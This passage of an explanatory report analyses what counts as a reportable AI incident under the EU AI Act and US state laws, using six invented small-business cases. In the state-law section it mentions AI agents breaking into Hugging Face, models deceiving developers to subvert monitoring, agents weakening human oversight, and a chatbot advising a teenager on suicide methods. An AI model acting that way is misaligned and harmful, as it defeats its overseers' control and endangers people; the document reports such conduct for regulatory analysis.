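- Case D: The shop has nothing to report, since a leaked address injures nobody in the sense of the rule, even if it puts the customer in danger.
- Case E: The directory has nothing to report, however much work the plumber loses.
- Case F: The tutoring company has nothing to report, because its app is not a medical device, although the maker of a chatbot sold to treat depression might have to report the same messages as a malfunction.

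## What counts as a serious incident in the EU AI Act

The European Union passed its general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, in 2024. The Act has the same 15-, 10- and 2-day deadlines as European medical device law but applies them to harms outside medicine, including discrimination and damage to property. It also gives businesses that use AI systems their own reporting duty. That duty starts in December 2027 at the earliest, so small businesses have about a year to prepare. The European Commission has so far published only draft guidance on the duty, and the details could still change.

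### Four kinds of harm

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" at least one of four results. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but left this definition alone, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows:

- (a) a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
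- (b) a disruption of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible
- (c) a breach of duties in EU law that exist to protect fundamental rights
- (d) serious damage to the environment or to property

The harm must have happened, so a near miss is not a serious incident. The word "serious" appears in (a), (b) and (d) but not in (c), whereas the OECD's definition requires a serious violation of rights. Read literally, (c) could make the unlawful rejection of a single job applicant a serious incident.

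DLA Piper (2025) notes that industry has criticised the Act for leaving many of these terms vague or undefined. "Incident" is one of them. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, published in September 2025, describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in how a system performs, and a malfunction as a failure to work as intended or to reach the performance stated in the provider's technical documents. Its examples of incidents and malfunctions are misclassifications, sharp drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour.

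The Commission lists biased recruitment software twice among its examples of serious incidents, so it evidently counts a biased CV screener as one, even though the screener may be working as its maker intended.

### Deployers of high-risk systems

The reporting duties apply only to high-risk AI systems. Under Article 6(1), a system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess that product before sale. This includes some medical devices. Under Article 6(2), a system is high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software, exam scoring and credit scoring as examples.

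Among the six invented businesses, only the staffing agency in case B clearly uses a high-risk system. Annex III does not list a shop's support bot or a directory's summaries. It is uncertain whether the clinic's chatbot in case A is high-risk. Annex III includes emergency patient triage, and some symptom checkers are medical devices that need an outside assessment, but a bot that only collects details before an appointment is probably neither. The tutoring app in case F would be closer to being high-risk if schools used it to grade pupils.

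The deployer's reporting duty in Article 26(5) apparently applies to firms of every size. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes only personal, non-professional use, so it covers a recruiter who works alone. The July 2026 amendments, in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), let small providers write simpler technical documents and run simpler quality systems, and they require member states to consider a small firm's economic viability when imposing penalties. None of these reliefs changes the reporting duty.

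The amended Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 26, with particular attention to smaller businesses. In June 2026 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the Act, was still working on guidelines for high-risk systems, according to the think tank CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

### What the deployer must do

The steps are short. Under Article 26(5), which AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* gives in full, a deployer that has identified a serious incident must act immediately and in this order:

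1. Tell the provider.
2. Tell the importer or distributor, and the market surveillance authority, which is the national body that polices products on sale.
3. If it can't reach the provider, take on the provider's own reporting duty under Article 73, with whatever adjustments are necessary.

An American hospital can usually let a device's manufacturer report to the regulator, but a European deployer has to notify the authority itself, even when it can reach the provider. The Act doesn't specify what that notice must contain, so a few sentences may be enough.

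The word "identified" is decisive, because an agency that never compares how men and women fare has not identified any disparity. Article 26(5) requires deployers to monitor a high-risk system on the basis of the provider's instructions for use. If those instructions tell the agency to compare results for men and women every month, it has to do so. If they don't mention it, the agency probably doesn't have to compare them. The 2026 amendments let deployers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect bias, but the same article makes clear that they don't have to look for bias.

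Deployers must also report some risks before anyone is harmed. If a deployer has reason to think that a high-risk system may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights even when used according to the instructions, it must tell the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay, and stop using the system. This is the Act's nearest equivalent to a hazard report. It could cost a small agency far more than an incident report, since the agency might have to go back to reading 500 CVs by hand.

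Article 26 does not require the deployer to tell the people it harmed. An agency must tell applicants that a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them, but the article does not require it to tell the women among them if it later finds that the system ranked women lower. Data-protection law has a better rule on telling affected people, at least for data leaks.

The deployer must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months if it controls them. An agency that discovers a problem in June can then check what the screener did in January.

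### The provider's deadlines

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authority in the country where they occurred. They must do so immediately after establishing that the system caused the harm or that there is a reasonable likelihood that it did. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives the outer limits:

| Event | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after becoming aware |
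| Death | 10 days after becoming aware |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days after becoming aware |

A provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later. It must also investigate without delay, assess the risk and correct the problem. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

A widespread infringement is a breach of EU law that harms the collective interests of people in several member states. The Commission reads the Act as applying the two-day deadline to such an infringement only if it is also a serious incident. A provider that sells the same biased screener in three countries might therefore have two days to report instead of fifteen. An agency in one of those countries would not know which deadline applied.

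The draft guidance interprets "immediately" in Article 26(5) as within 24 hours, which Taylor Wessing (2025) calls pragmatic. A deployer may also treat a provider that hasn't answered within 24 hours as unreachable.

Suppose the agency in case B identifies the pattern at 9 a.m. on Monday 10 January 2028. It must tell the provider, any importer or distributor, and the authority by 9 a.m. on Tuesday. If it emails the provider right at that deadline, the provider has until Wednesday 26 January to report. If the provider hasn't answered by 9 a.m. on Wednesday 12 January, the agency takes on the provider's reporting duty. The agency's 15 days presumably run from the day it became aware, so it must report by 25 January. An agency that emails its provider at 5 p.m. on a Friday could take on the reporting duty at 5 p.m. on Saturday.

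Twenty-four hours is the shortest deadline that any of the laws covered so far sets for a small business, a third of the GDPR's 72 hours. It is reasonable for a message to the provider but harsh for a message to the authority, because a recruiter with two staff may spend most of the day finding out which authority to contact.

The Act is unclear about whose knowledge starts the provider's deadline. Article 73 counts from the day the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware. The reference to the deployer most naturally means one that has taken over the provider's duty. On a stricter reading, a deployer's knowledge could start the provider's deadline before the provider knows of the incident. The Commission's summary of the deadlines mentions only the provider's awareness, which supports the first reading.

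Under Article 73, a deployer that takes over must also inform the authority before its investigation alters the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. The Commission counts configuration changes and edits to log files as such alterations. A clinic's natural reaction to a dangerous chatbot answer is to rewrite the chatbot's instructions, which could destroy the best evidence. Switching the system off and saving the transcripts is safer, though the Commission's draft doesn't address that case.

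### Is the guidance final?

The European Commission does not appear to have finalised its guidance on serious incidents as of early December 2026. Article 73 required it to issue the guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft and a reporting template in September 2025 and took comments until 7 November. Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Commission was still offering both documents as drafts that May.

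The draft is also incomplete. Its list of situations in which a provider counts as unreachable has one entry followed by a placeholder, and an example the Commission promises elsewhere is missing.

### Causation and user error

Under the draft, an incident counts as causal if the harm "in its concrete form" would not have occurred without it, which lawyers call a but-for test. In case A, the chatbot's advice meets this test if earlier treatment would have limited the damage from the heart attack. The patient might have had the heart attack whatever the chatbot wrote, but the harm in its concrete form is the worse outcome.

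The clinic doesn't have to prove that the delay worsened the damage, because a likely causal link is enough. It is less clear how likely the link must be, because the draft treats "reasonably likely" and "more probable" as the same standard. A 30 percent chance that the delay worsened the damage might be a reasonable likelihood, but it is not more probable than not. Article 73 uses only the lower standard, "reasonable likelihood", so the clinic would be wise to follow that. Even then, it needs more evidence than under the American rule for hospitals, where it is enough that a device may have contributed.

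The link between an AI system's output and the harm may be indirect. In the Commission's examples, a doctor chooses the wrong treatment after relying on an incorrect AI analysis of a scan, or an employer interviews only the candidates that a biased AI screener let through. In both cases, a person makes a decision between the output and the harm. This matters for small deployers because their staff will usually have read the output before acting on it.

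The draft excludes incidents that result from "wrong, unexpected use and unexpected errors" by users. The system must have been in use for its intended purpose or in a reasonably foreseeable misuse. The provider defines the intended purpose in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. A misuse is reasonably foreseeable if it could result from predictable human behaviour.

If a recruiter trusts a screener's bad ranking, the incident counts because that mistake is entirely predictable. If the recruiter uses the same screener to choose tenants for a flat, the provider has a good argument that the incident doesn't count. Many ordinary mistakes fall between these cases, such as uploading last year's job description. The Commission doesn't explain how to decide whether an error was unexpected, and the provider has an obvious reason to say it was. Under American device law, this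 question doesn't arise because user error counts.

### Rights infringements "on a large scale"

Article 3(49)(c) does not say that an infringement must be serious, but the Commission reads that requirement into it. It argues that Article 73 is about serious incidents, so only infringements that significantly interfere with rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights "on a large scale" should be reportable. Otherwise, it says, authorities would receive reports that call for no action. Its examples include a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender and a biometric system that frequently misidentifies people of different ethnic backgrounds.

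One of the Commission's examples of indirect causation fits badly with the requirement that a rights infringement be large-scale. A credit-scoring system wrongly marks one person as unreliable, and a lender refuses the loan. The Commission uses this to illustrate how a system can indirectly cause the serious harms in Article 3(49), but a single refused loan is not a large-scale infringement. Its credit example for rights infringements is a system that excludes whole categories of people, such as those from certain neighbourhoods.

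The two passages can be reconciled by treating causation and seriousness as separate tests, so that an event can pass the first and fail the second. The loan example would then show only how a chain of causes works. But the refused loan doesn't clearly fit any of the four harms. Nobody is injured, no property is damaged, and an honest mistake about one person's finances isn't discrimination. The closest fit is an infringement of data-protection law, which requires personal data to be accurate and protects a Charter right, and that infringement affects one person.

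The choice of reading determines whether a small credit broker reports every wrongful refusal or none until a pattern appears. The large-scale reading will probably prevail, since the Commission gives a reason for it and the loan example may just be careless drafting. But guidance can't amend a statute, and Article 3(49) doesn't mention scale, so a court could read it literally. A deployer that doesn't report one clear case of discrimination is therefore relying on draft guidance.

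The Commission gives no number for "large scale" and doesn't explain whose scale counts. Suppose the agency in case B screens 500 people a year, half of them women. If only the people this agency screens count, 250 women may or may not be enough. If everyone the system screens counts, and the provider serves 200 similar agencies, the figure is 50,000 women. The examples describe systems, not individual users, which suggests the second way of counting. Only the provider can calculate that total, so the agency should notify it in every case with a single email.

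### Serious harm to health and property

The draft's list of serious harms to health is broader than the one in the FDA's rule. It includes any condition that requires hospitalisation or lengthens a hospital stay, whereas the FDA does not count a hospital stay alone. It also includes psychological disease serious enough to impair day-to-day functioning, which would matter in case F if the teenager became ill after reading the messages and the app were high-risk.

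For property, the Commission first asks whether the damage leaves a thing unfit for its intended use. The cost is not decisive, but it "should in any case exceed 5% of the purchase price". The floor for a €20,000 van is €1,000:

- A dent that costs €1,500 to repair is above the floor, but the van still drives, so the damage isn't serious on this ground.
- A broken part that stops the van and costs €900 to replace is below the floor, so it isn't serious either.
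- A destroyed €30 kettle passes both tests, because the loss is 100 percent of the price.

The third result is unreasonable, and the Commission presumably doesn't want reports about kettles. It says elsewhere that assessments of seriousness should generally consider the scale, scope and monetary value of the harm, which should exclude such reports. A minimum value in euros would have been easier to apply.

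The test also makes little sense for money. The customers in case C lost about $40 each, but nothing they own has stopped working, and cash has no purchase price. A large enough loss might still qualify under other factors in the draft, particularly its effect on someone's livelihood, but the draft gives no example of such a loss. This is a serious omission because most harm that shops and online services do with AI is likely to be financial. The omission affects few of them, though, while their bots are not high-risk.

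### When a deployer becomes the provider

A deployer can take on the provider's duties without being abandoned by its supplier. activeMind.legal's *Article 25* reproduces the rule, under which a business counts as the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

1. It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
2. It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system stays high-risk.
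3. It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

The first is the easiest to do by accident. Software companies often sell products for customers to rebrand, and a staffing agency that adds its logo to a CV screener becomes the provider. A contract can assign the duties differently, so the agency should read it before adding the logo. A shop that puts its name on a support bot doesn't become the provider this way, because the bot isn't high-risk.

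A substantial modification is a change after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in its original assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or changes the purpose the provider assessed. Using a slider that the provider built for the purpose should not count, since the provider must have foreseen it. Retraining the screener on the agency's own past hires probably does. Custom instructions fall somewhere in between, and the guidelines that CERRE mentions will have to address them.

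The third way matters most for anyone who builds tools from a general chatbot. AI Act Register Pilot, a compliance product, gives the example of a business that becomes the provider of a high-risk system by connecting a general-purpose model to its CV screening. If the clinic in case A built its triage tool from a general chatbot, it might fall entirely outside American device law, but under Article 25 it could have all the duties of a provider, including the 15-day report and the investigation, for a model it can't inspect.

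Under the 2026 amendments, the original provider stops being the provider of that particular system, but it must help the new provider by handing over technical documents, describing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing. These duties don't apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one. Chatbot companies have a strong incentive to put that in their terms, and a clinic that didn't read them would have no right to this help.

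### Overlap with other reporting laws

Some businesses already report incidents under other EU laws, and Article 73 tries to spare them from reporting twice. If a provider of an Annex III system has equivalent duties elsewhere, it reports only infringements of fundamental rights under the AI Act. The Commission discusses three such laws:

- NIS2, a cybersecurity directive for essential and important organisations, requires an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notice.
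- DORA, a regulation on digital resilience, requires financial firms to report major computer incidents.
- The Critical Entities Resilience Directive requires operators of essential services to report significant disruptions within 24 hours.

In one example, an electricity system uses a stand-in for household income to decide whose power to cut, so poor districts lose power more often. The other laws cover the power cuts, but the operator would still report the discrimination under the AI Act.

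Medical devices have a similar rule. If the chatbot in case A is a medical device, the provider reports the patient's injury under the EU's device regulation and only rights infringements under the AI Act. This exception applies to reports under Article 73, but Article 26(5) has no matching one for deployers, so the clinic may still have to tell the provider and the authority about the injury. This is an inference from the two texts, and the Commission should settle it, because a clinic would reasonably assume that the exception also covered its own reports.

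A leak of personal data from a high-risk system could require a GDPR notice as well as an AI Act report. The Commission has promised to explain that overlap later.

Under the 2026 amendments, a provider generally reports to the AI Office instead of a national authority if the same company or group developed both the high-risk system and the general-purpose model it is built on. Deployers outside that group still report to national authorities. For example, if a French agency uses a screener from such a provider whose European representative is in Ireland, the agency reports to the French authority and the provider reports to the AI Office, which passes the provider's report to the Irish authority. Both reports should still reach the Commission, since national authorities must immediately notify it of any serious incident.

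### What is in force now

Article 73 applies from 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general start date. The European Parliament and Council postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The postponed Section 3 includes Article 25 (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 25*) and Article 26.

| Rule | Start date |
|---|---|
| Article 73 (provider's report) | 2 August 2026 |
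| Articles 25 and 26 for Annex III uses, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 25 and 26 for regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

On paper, providers of high-risk systems already have to report serious incidents, while deployers don't yet have to tell providers about them. In practice, Article 73 probably binds almost nobody. This is an inference from two parts of the Act. Section 1 contains the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so no system is formally high-risk under them until December 2027. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system that was on the market before the Chapter III date only if its design changes significantly from that date on, which seems to exempt every recruitment tool on sale today.

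A small deployer has no duty under Article 26(5) before December 2027, whether or not Article 73 already applies to providers of systems on the Annex III list. One argument that it does apply is that a CV screener is plainly on the list, but this is weak while the article that gives the list its legal effect is not in force. A better argument is that the legislators would have postponed Article 73 too if they had wanted it to wait, though an oversight would explain this just as well. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty that does not depend on these dates, and OpenAI told the AI Office about its models' break-in at Hugging Face, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026).

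The exemption for older systems will still matter after the start date, because it depends on when the first unit of a given type and model went on sale, not when a particular customer bought one. If a provider launched its screener in 2027 and never significantly changed the design, an agency that subscribes in 2029 would apparently have no incident duty. The agency can't see the launch date or the design history, so it would have to ask the provider. Because software changes often, few products may keep the exemption for long, but that depends on what counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

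For now, if a small European business harms someone with an AI output, any duty to report it would come from the GDPR or a sector-specific law, and usually neither requires a report.

### The six cases under the AI Act

These verdicts use the rules as they will stand once Article 26 takes effect and assume that the exemption for older systems doesn't apply.

- Case A: The clinic must tell the provider and the authority within 24 hours if the chatbot is a high-risk triage tool and its advice probably made the patient worse, but it has no duty if the bot is an ordinary intake form.
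- Case B: The agency must report within 24 hours of identifying the pattern, provided that the bias is on a large enough scale, which makes this the only case that the Act clearly reaches.
- Case C: The shop has nothing to report, because a support bot is not a high-risk system, however many customers lose money.
- Case D: The shop has nothing to report under the AI Act, though its duty under the GDPR remains.
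- Case E: The directory has nothing to report, because writing summaries of tradespeople is not a high-risk use.
- Case F: The tutoring company probably has nothing to report, but if its app were high-risk it would have to tell the provider and the authority about the danger and stop using the bot, even with no known injury.

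## What counts as an incident in US state AI laws

The United States has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act, so American rules on AI incidents come mostly from the states. Some state laws apply only to companies that train the largest models. Others apply to anyone who uses AI for a particular purpose, such as hiring or companionship, so they can cover small businesses.

### California's critical safety incidents

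California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, became law in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the act in an archive of AI laws, gives the definition of a critical safety incident. Any of four events qualifies:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model produces), alters them or takes a copy, and this results in death or bodily injury.
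2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros.

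The separate definition of "catastrophic risk" requires a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; act without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evade the control of its developer or user.

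The conduct test excludes more incidents than the death threshold does. Suppose the chatbot in case A runs on a frontier model, and after a faulty update 60 patients at different clinics die because it told them to wait. Even if a regulator counted the 60 deaths as one incident, it would probably not be a critical safety incident under the second part of the definition. Wrongly reassuring a patient is not help with a weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from control, and a nurse who did the same might be negligent but would not have committed murder.

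The third part requires only one injured person, but the act doesn't define "loss of control". In the ordinary sense, a chatbot that answers patients' questions badly isn't out of control, because it is still doing the task it was deployed for. A lawyer could try to stretch the phrase to cover dangerous advice.

Case C comes closer than case A to the conduct the act covers, because the act's list of crimes includes theft by false pretences and the bot that cost customers money was unsupervised. But that crime requires an intention to deceive. Even if 200 shops had the same fault, the $2.4 million in losses would have to be more than 400 times larger to meet the act's damage threshold.

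Only the fourth part can apply before anyone is hurt. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), amendments to the bill that addressed opponents' concerns limited some categories of critical safety incident to those that result in harm.

A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report need only include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. The developer can amend it later. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and from 2027 the office will give the legislature and governor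 an anonymised summary each year.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A California official told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that OpenAI did notify the EU authorities.

### New York's shorter deadline

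New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final version uses California's definition of a critical safety incident, as Sidhu and colleagues confirm. An earlier version set the threshold at the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or $1 billion in damage.

Developers will report incidents to a new office within New York's Department of Financial Services, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A developer has 72 hours to report after determining that an incident has occurred, or after learning enough to reasonably believe that one has, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A developer that discovers and confirms an incident at noon on Monday 4 January 2027 must report it to New York by noon on Thursday 7 January and to California by 19 January.

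The "reasonable belief" wording improves on the SEC's materiality rule because a developer in New York can't gain time by delaying its decision. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes a 24-hour rule for imminent danger that matches California's.

Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law with incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

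### Why neither law reaches a small deployer

Both reporting duties fall on frontier developers. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model using the required amount of computing power. A clinic that subscribes to a chatbot is outside the law because it hasn't trained a model. The company that built the chatbot on someone else's model is usually outside it too.

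SB 53 requires any company that has trained a frontier model to report incidents, even if it has no revenue. The law's $500 million revenue threshold applies to other duties, such as publishing a safety framework. A national hospital chain that only uses a frontier model would not have to report.

Customising a model does not turn a deployer into a developer. The law counts the computing power used for later adjustments towards a model's total, but a developer must itself have used the full amount required. An agency that retrains a screener on its past hires uses a tiny fraction of that. This burdens small businesses much less than Article 25 of the EU AI Act, under which the same agency could become the provider.

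The California legislature did this on purpose. Its findings refer to avoiding burdens on smaller companies behind the frontier, but add that those companies' models may need legislation in future. From 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and its developers. The review doesn't cover the definition of a critical safety incident, so it could lead to the law covering more companies but not more kinds of harm.

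SB 53 gives small deployers two ways to raise a problem. Members of the public, including shop owners, can report critical safety incidents through the same office. The office must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's. More usefully, when a frontier developer releases a new model, it must publish a way for people to contact it. Wei and Heim found that some developers had no channel for reports of harm, so a published contact is an improvement, although the law doesn't require anyone to act on the messages.

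### Colorado's repealed notice to the attorney general

Colorado had come closest to a duty that would fit a small deployer. Its 2024 AI act, SB 24-205, covered "high-risk" systems used in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and loans. If a deployer discovered that its system had caused algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in treatment on grounds such as sex or race, it had 90 days to notify the state attorney general. The act exempted many deployers with fewer than 50 employees from its heavier paperwork, including risk-management programmes and impact assessments, but not from this notice. The agency in case B would have had to send one whatever its size.

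No deployer ever had to report algorithmic discrimination under Colorado's original AI Act, which was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports. According to Alston & Bird, the new law removes the concept of algorithmic discrimination and the duties to avoid and report it.

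Colorado's law no longer requires deployers to tell the attorney general about algorithmic discrimination. The small-business exemption has apparently been removed too, so a recruiter with three staff would owe the same notices as a bank. The evidence that it was removed is a guide by GLACIS (2026), a compliance vendor, so a small firm should check the statute before relying on it.

Those notices go to consumers. The new law applies when automated technology materially influences a "consequential decision" about education, employment, property, lending, insurance, health care or essential government services (DLA Piper, 2026). Deployers must tell people before using the technology on them and, if the outcome is adverse, explain the technology's role and offer a meaningful human review. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a pending lawsuit by the AI developer xAI delays it. Only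 the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, though Alston & Bird notes that consumers can still sue over unlawful discrimination.

An adverse outcome isn't an incident, since some applicants have to be rejected, and those the screener rejected for good reasons get the same explanation as those it rejected unfairly. Suppose the agency in case B turns down 200 women in a year. Each can ask a person to review her CV, which may well help her. But nobody can tell from 200 separate explanations that the screener ranks women lower, and if the agency discovers this itself, the law doesn't require it to give any further notice.

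*Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, lists reports to the attorney general among the important requirements that the state removed. Critics of the old act had argued that its obligations would stifle innovation. That complaint makes much more sense for annual impact assessments, which cost money even when nothing goes wrong, than for a report required only after a business finds that its software discriminates.

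### Companion chatbots

California's SB 243 (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB-243*, 2025) became law in October 2025. It covers companion chatbots, which hold human-like conversations, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many sessions. The definition excludes bots used only for customer service, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, so it doesn't cover the shops in cases C and D. An operator is anyone who offers Californians access to a companion chatbot. The law sets no minimum size for operators, so a two-person company can be one.

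From 1 July 2027, operators must report annually to California's Office of Suicide Prevention. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, operators must report how many times they referred users to a crisis service, such as a suicide hotline, in the preceding calendar year. They must also describe their protocols for responding to users' suicidal thoughts and for stopping the chatbot from discussing suicidal ideation or actions with them. The report can't include personal information, and the office will post the data online.

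A crisis referral usually means that the safeguard worked. Suppose two apps have the same number of users. One detects 400 people in distress, gives each a hotline number and reports 400 referrals. The other encourages self-harm, like the bot in case F, refers nobody and reports zero. Someone comparing the two figures on the office's website could easily conclude that the second app was safer.

An earlier draft of the bill was better. According to another analysis by the California Legislature, it would have required operators to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide, and to undergo regular independent audits. The count of times the chatbot raised the subject, which was later removed, was the closest thing in the bill to a count of incidents. It would have been imperfect, since an operator whose filters miss a dangerous message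 won't count it either, but it would at least have measured what the chatbot did wrong.

In September 2026, California added SB 1119, a law on children's use of companion chatbots. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, its operator must alert the child's parents. This is the closest any of these state laws comes to requiring notice of a single dangerous event, and the notice goes to people who can act on it the same day. However, the child's state of mind triggers the alert, not the bot's conduct. If the bot in case F treats the teenager's messages as ordinary conversation, no alert goes out, however bad its replies are.

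SB 1119 also requires independent child safety audits and lets a child who suffers actual harm sue, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). An audit might find the messages that the detector missed, while a lawsuit would reveal them only after a child had been harmed.

### Work and health laws from 2026

*California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises another group of AI laws that the state's governor signed on 30 September 2026. One requires employers to disclose when an AI system causes a mass layoff, relocation or termination. The software may have worked perfectly, and that may be the reason for the layoff. A six-person clinic is probably too small to have a mass layoff.

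As the governor's office describes them, the other work and health laws in the group regulate how businesses use AI but do not require reports of failures. SB 947 stops employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss staff. Another law protects the right of doctors and other licensed providers to use their own judgement when AI tools contribute to care, and developers of clinical decision tools must take reasonable steps to reduce known or predictable bias. The summary mentions no requirement for a clinic to tell anyone if it finds that such a tool has misjudged a patient.

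### Federal proposals and White House measures

The federal measures of late 2026 concern AI developers. Merken and Scarcella describe a bill in Congress that would require AI companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as a system's attempts to evade human oversight. In October, a White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to immediately disclose incidents involving their models (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The task force's remit includes breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules), and an official is designing the process for laboratories to report them.

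Three federal agencies also published voluntary practices that month for companies that train and evaluate advanced AI agents. They define a control incident as a significant action that an agent takes without being told to, and that weakens the limits or human oversight its operator set. Hoefer notes that this counts even if nobody outside the company is affected. A near miss is an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. This threshold is far lower than SB 53's, but it concerns agents that cross their limits, and the chatbots in the six cases mostly gave bad answers while staying within their limits.

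### Between catastrophe and the single harm

| Law | Who has the duty | Event | Who gets the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | Office within the Department of Financial Services |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Deployers of automated tools in consequential decisions | Adverse outcome for one person | That person |
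| California SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Crisis referrals, as a yearly total | Office of Suicide Prevention, then the public |
| California SB 1119 | Operators of companion chatbots that children use | Detected threat of self-harm | Parents |

The first two laws use a general concept of an incident but set the threshold so high that a business of ordinary size will never meet it. The last three apply to small businesses, but each covers only one kind of harm or decision. If a clinic chatbot's advice injures 20 people, or a support bot costs 60,000 customers $40 each, none of the five laws requires anyone in the supply chain to report the failure to a regulator.

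Narrow laws are easier for a small firm to follow. An operator can count crisis referrals without a lawyer and doesn't have to estimate catastrophic risk. But, as with data-breach lists, lawmakers have to think of a harm before the law can cover it, and often they do so only after someone has suffered it. SB 1119 is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after ChatGPT advised him on methods. A law covering the plumber in case E would presumably have to wait until a major defamation scandal got a legislator's attention.

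Most of the pressure for change in 2026 has concerned catastrophic incidents. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that Governor Newsom ordered the plans after the summer's rogue-agent incidents, reviving parts of a stricter bill he had vetoed. GovAI's recommendations, which include reporting near misses, are also aimed at frontier developers. These changes could fix the threshold that the Hugging Face hack did not meet and still add no duties for the businesses in the six cases or their providers.

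### The six cases under state AI laws

These verdicts use the rules due to apply by July 2027 and suppose that each business serves people in California, Colorado and New York.

- Case A: The clinic has no incident to report, though in Colorado it may owe the patient an explanation if the chatbot's answer counts as an adverse decision about health care.
- Case B: The agency must tell Colorado applicants about the screener and offer the rejected ones an explanation and a human review, but it need not tell the attorney general that the screener ranks women lower.
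- Case C: The shop has nothing to report, because a support bot is not a companion chatbot and an invented refund policy is nowhere near a catastrophe.
- Case D: The shop has nothing to report under the AI laws, which leaves only the state breach laws.
- Case E: The directory has nothing to report, because none of these laws covers a false statement about a tradesperson.
- Case F: If the tutoring bot counts as a companion chatbot, the company must alert the parents when it detects a threat of self-harm and must report its yearly total of crisis referrals, but it doesn't have to report what the bot wrote.

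## Harmful outputs that breach-style rules handle poorly

The state AI laws leave most of the six cases unreported. Extending breach notification, which small businesses already know, to any harmful output would work quite well for a few kinds of harm but badly for most, because legislators wrote breach laws with stolen databases in mind.

### What breach laws take for granted

When somebody steals a database, legislators can assume six things:

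1. Somebody acted without authority, for example by breaking in.
2. The thing they reached is on a list of protected objects, such as personal data or card numbers.
3. The event has a date, so everyone can tell when it happened and who was exposed.
4. The business can draw up a list of the people affected.
5. Somebody holds logs that show what happened.
6. The people who get the notice can do something about it, such as change a password.

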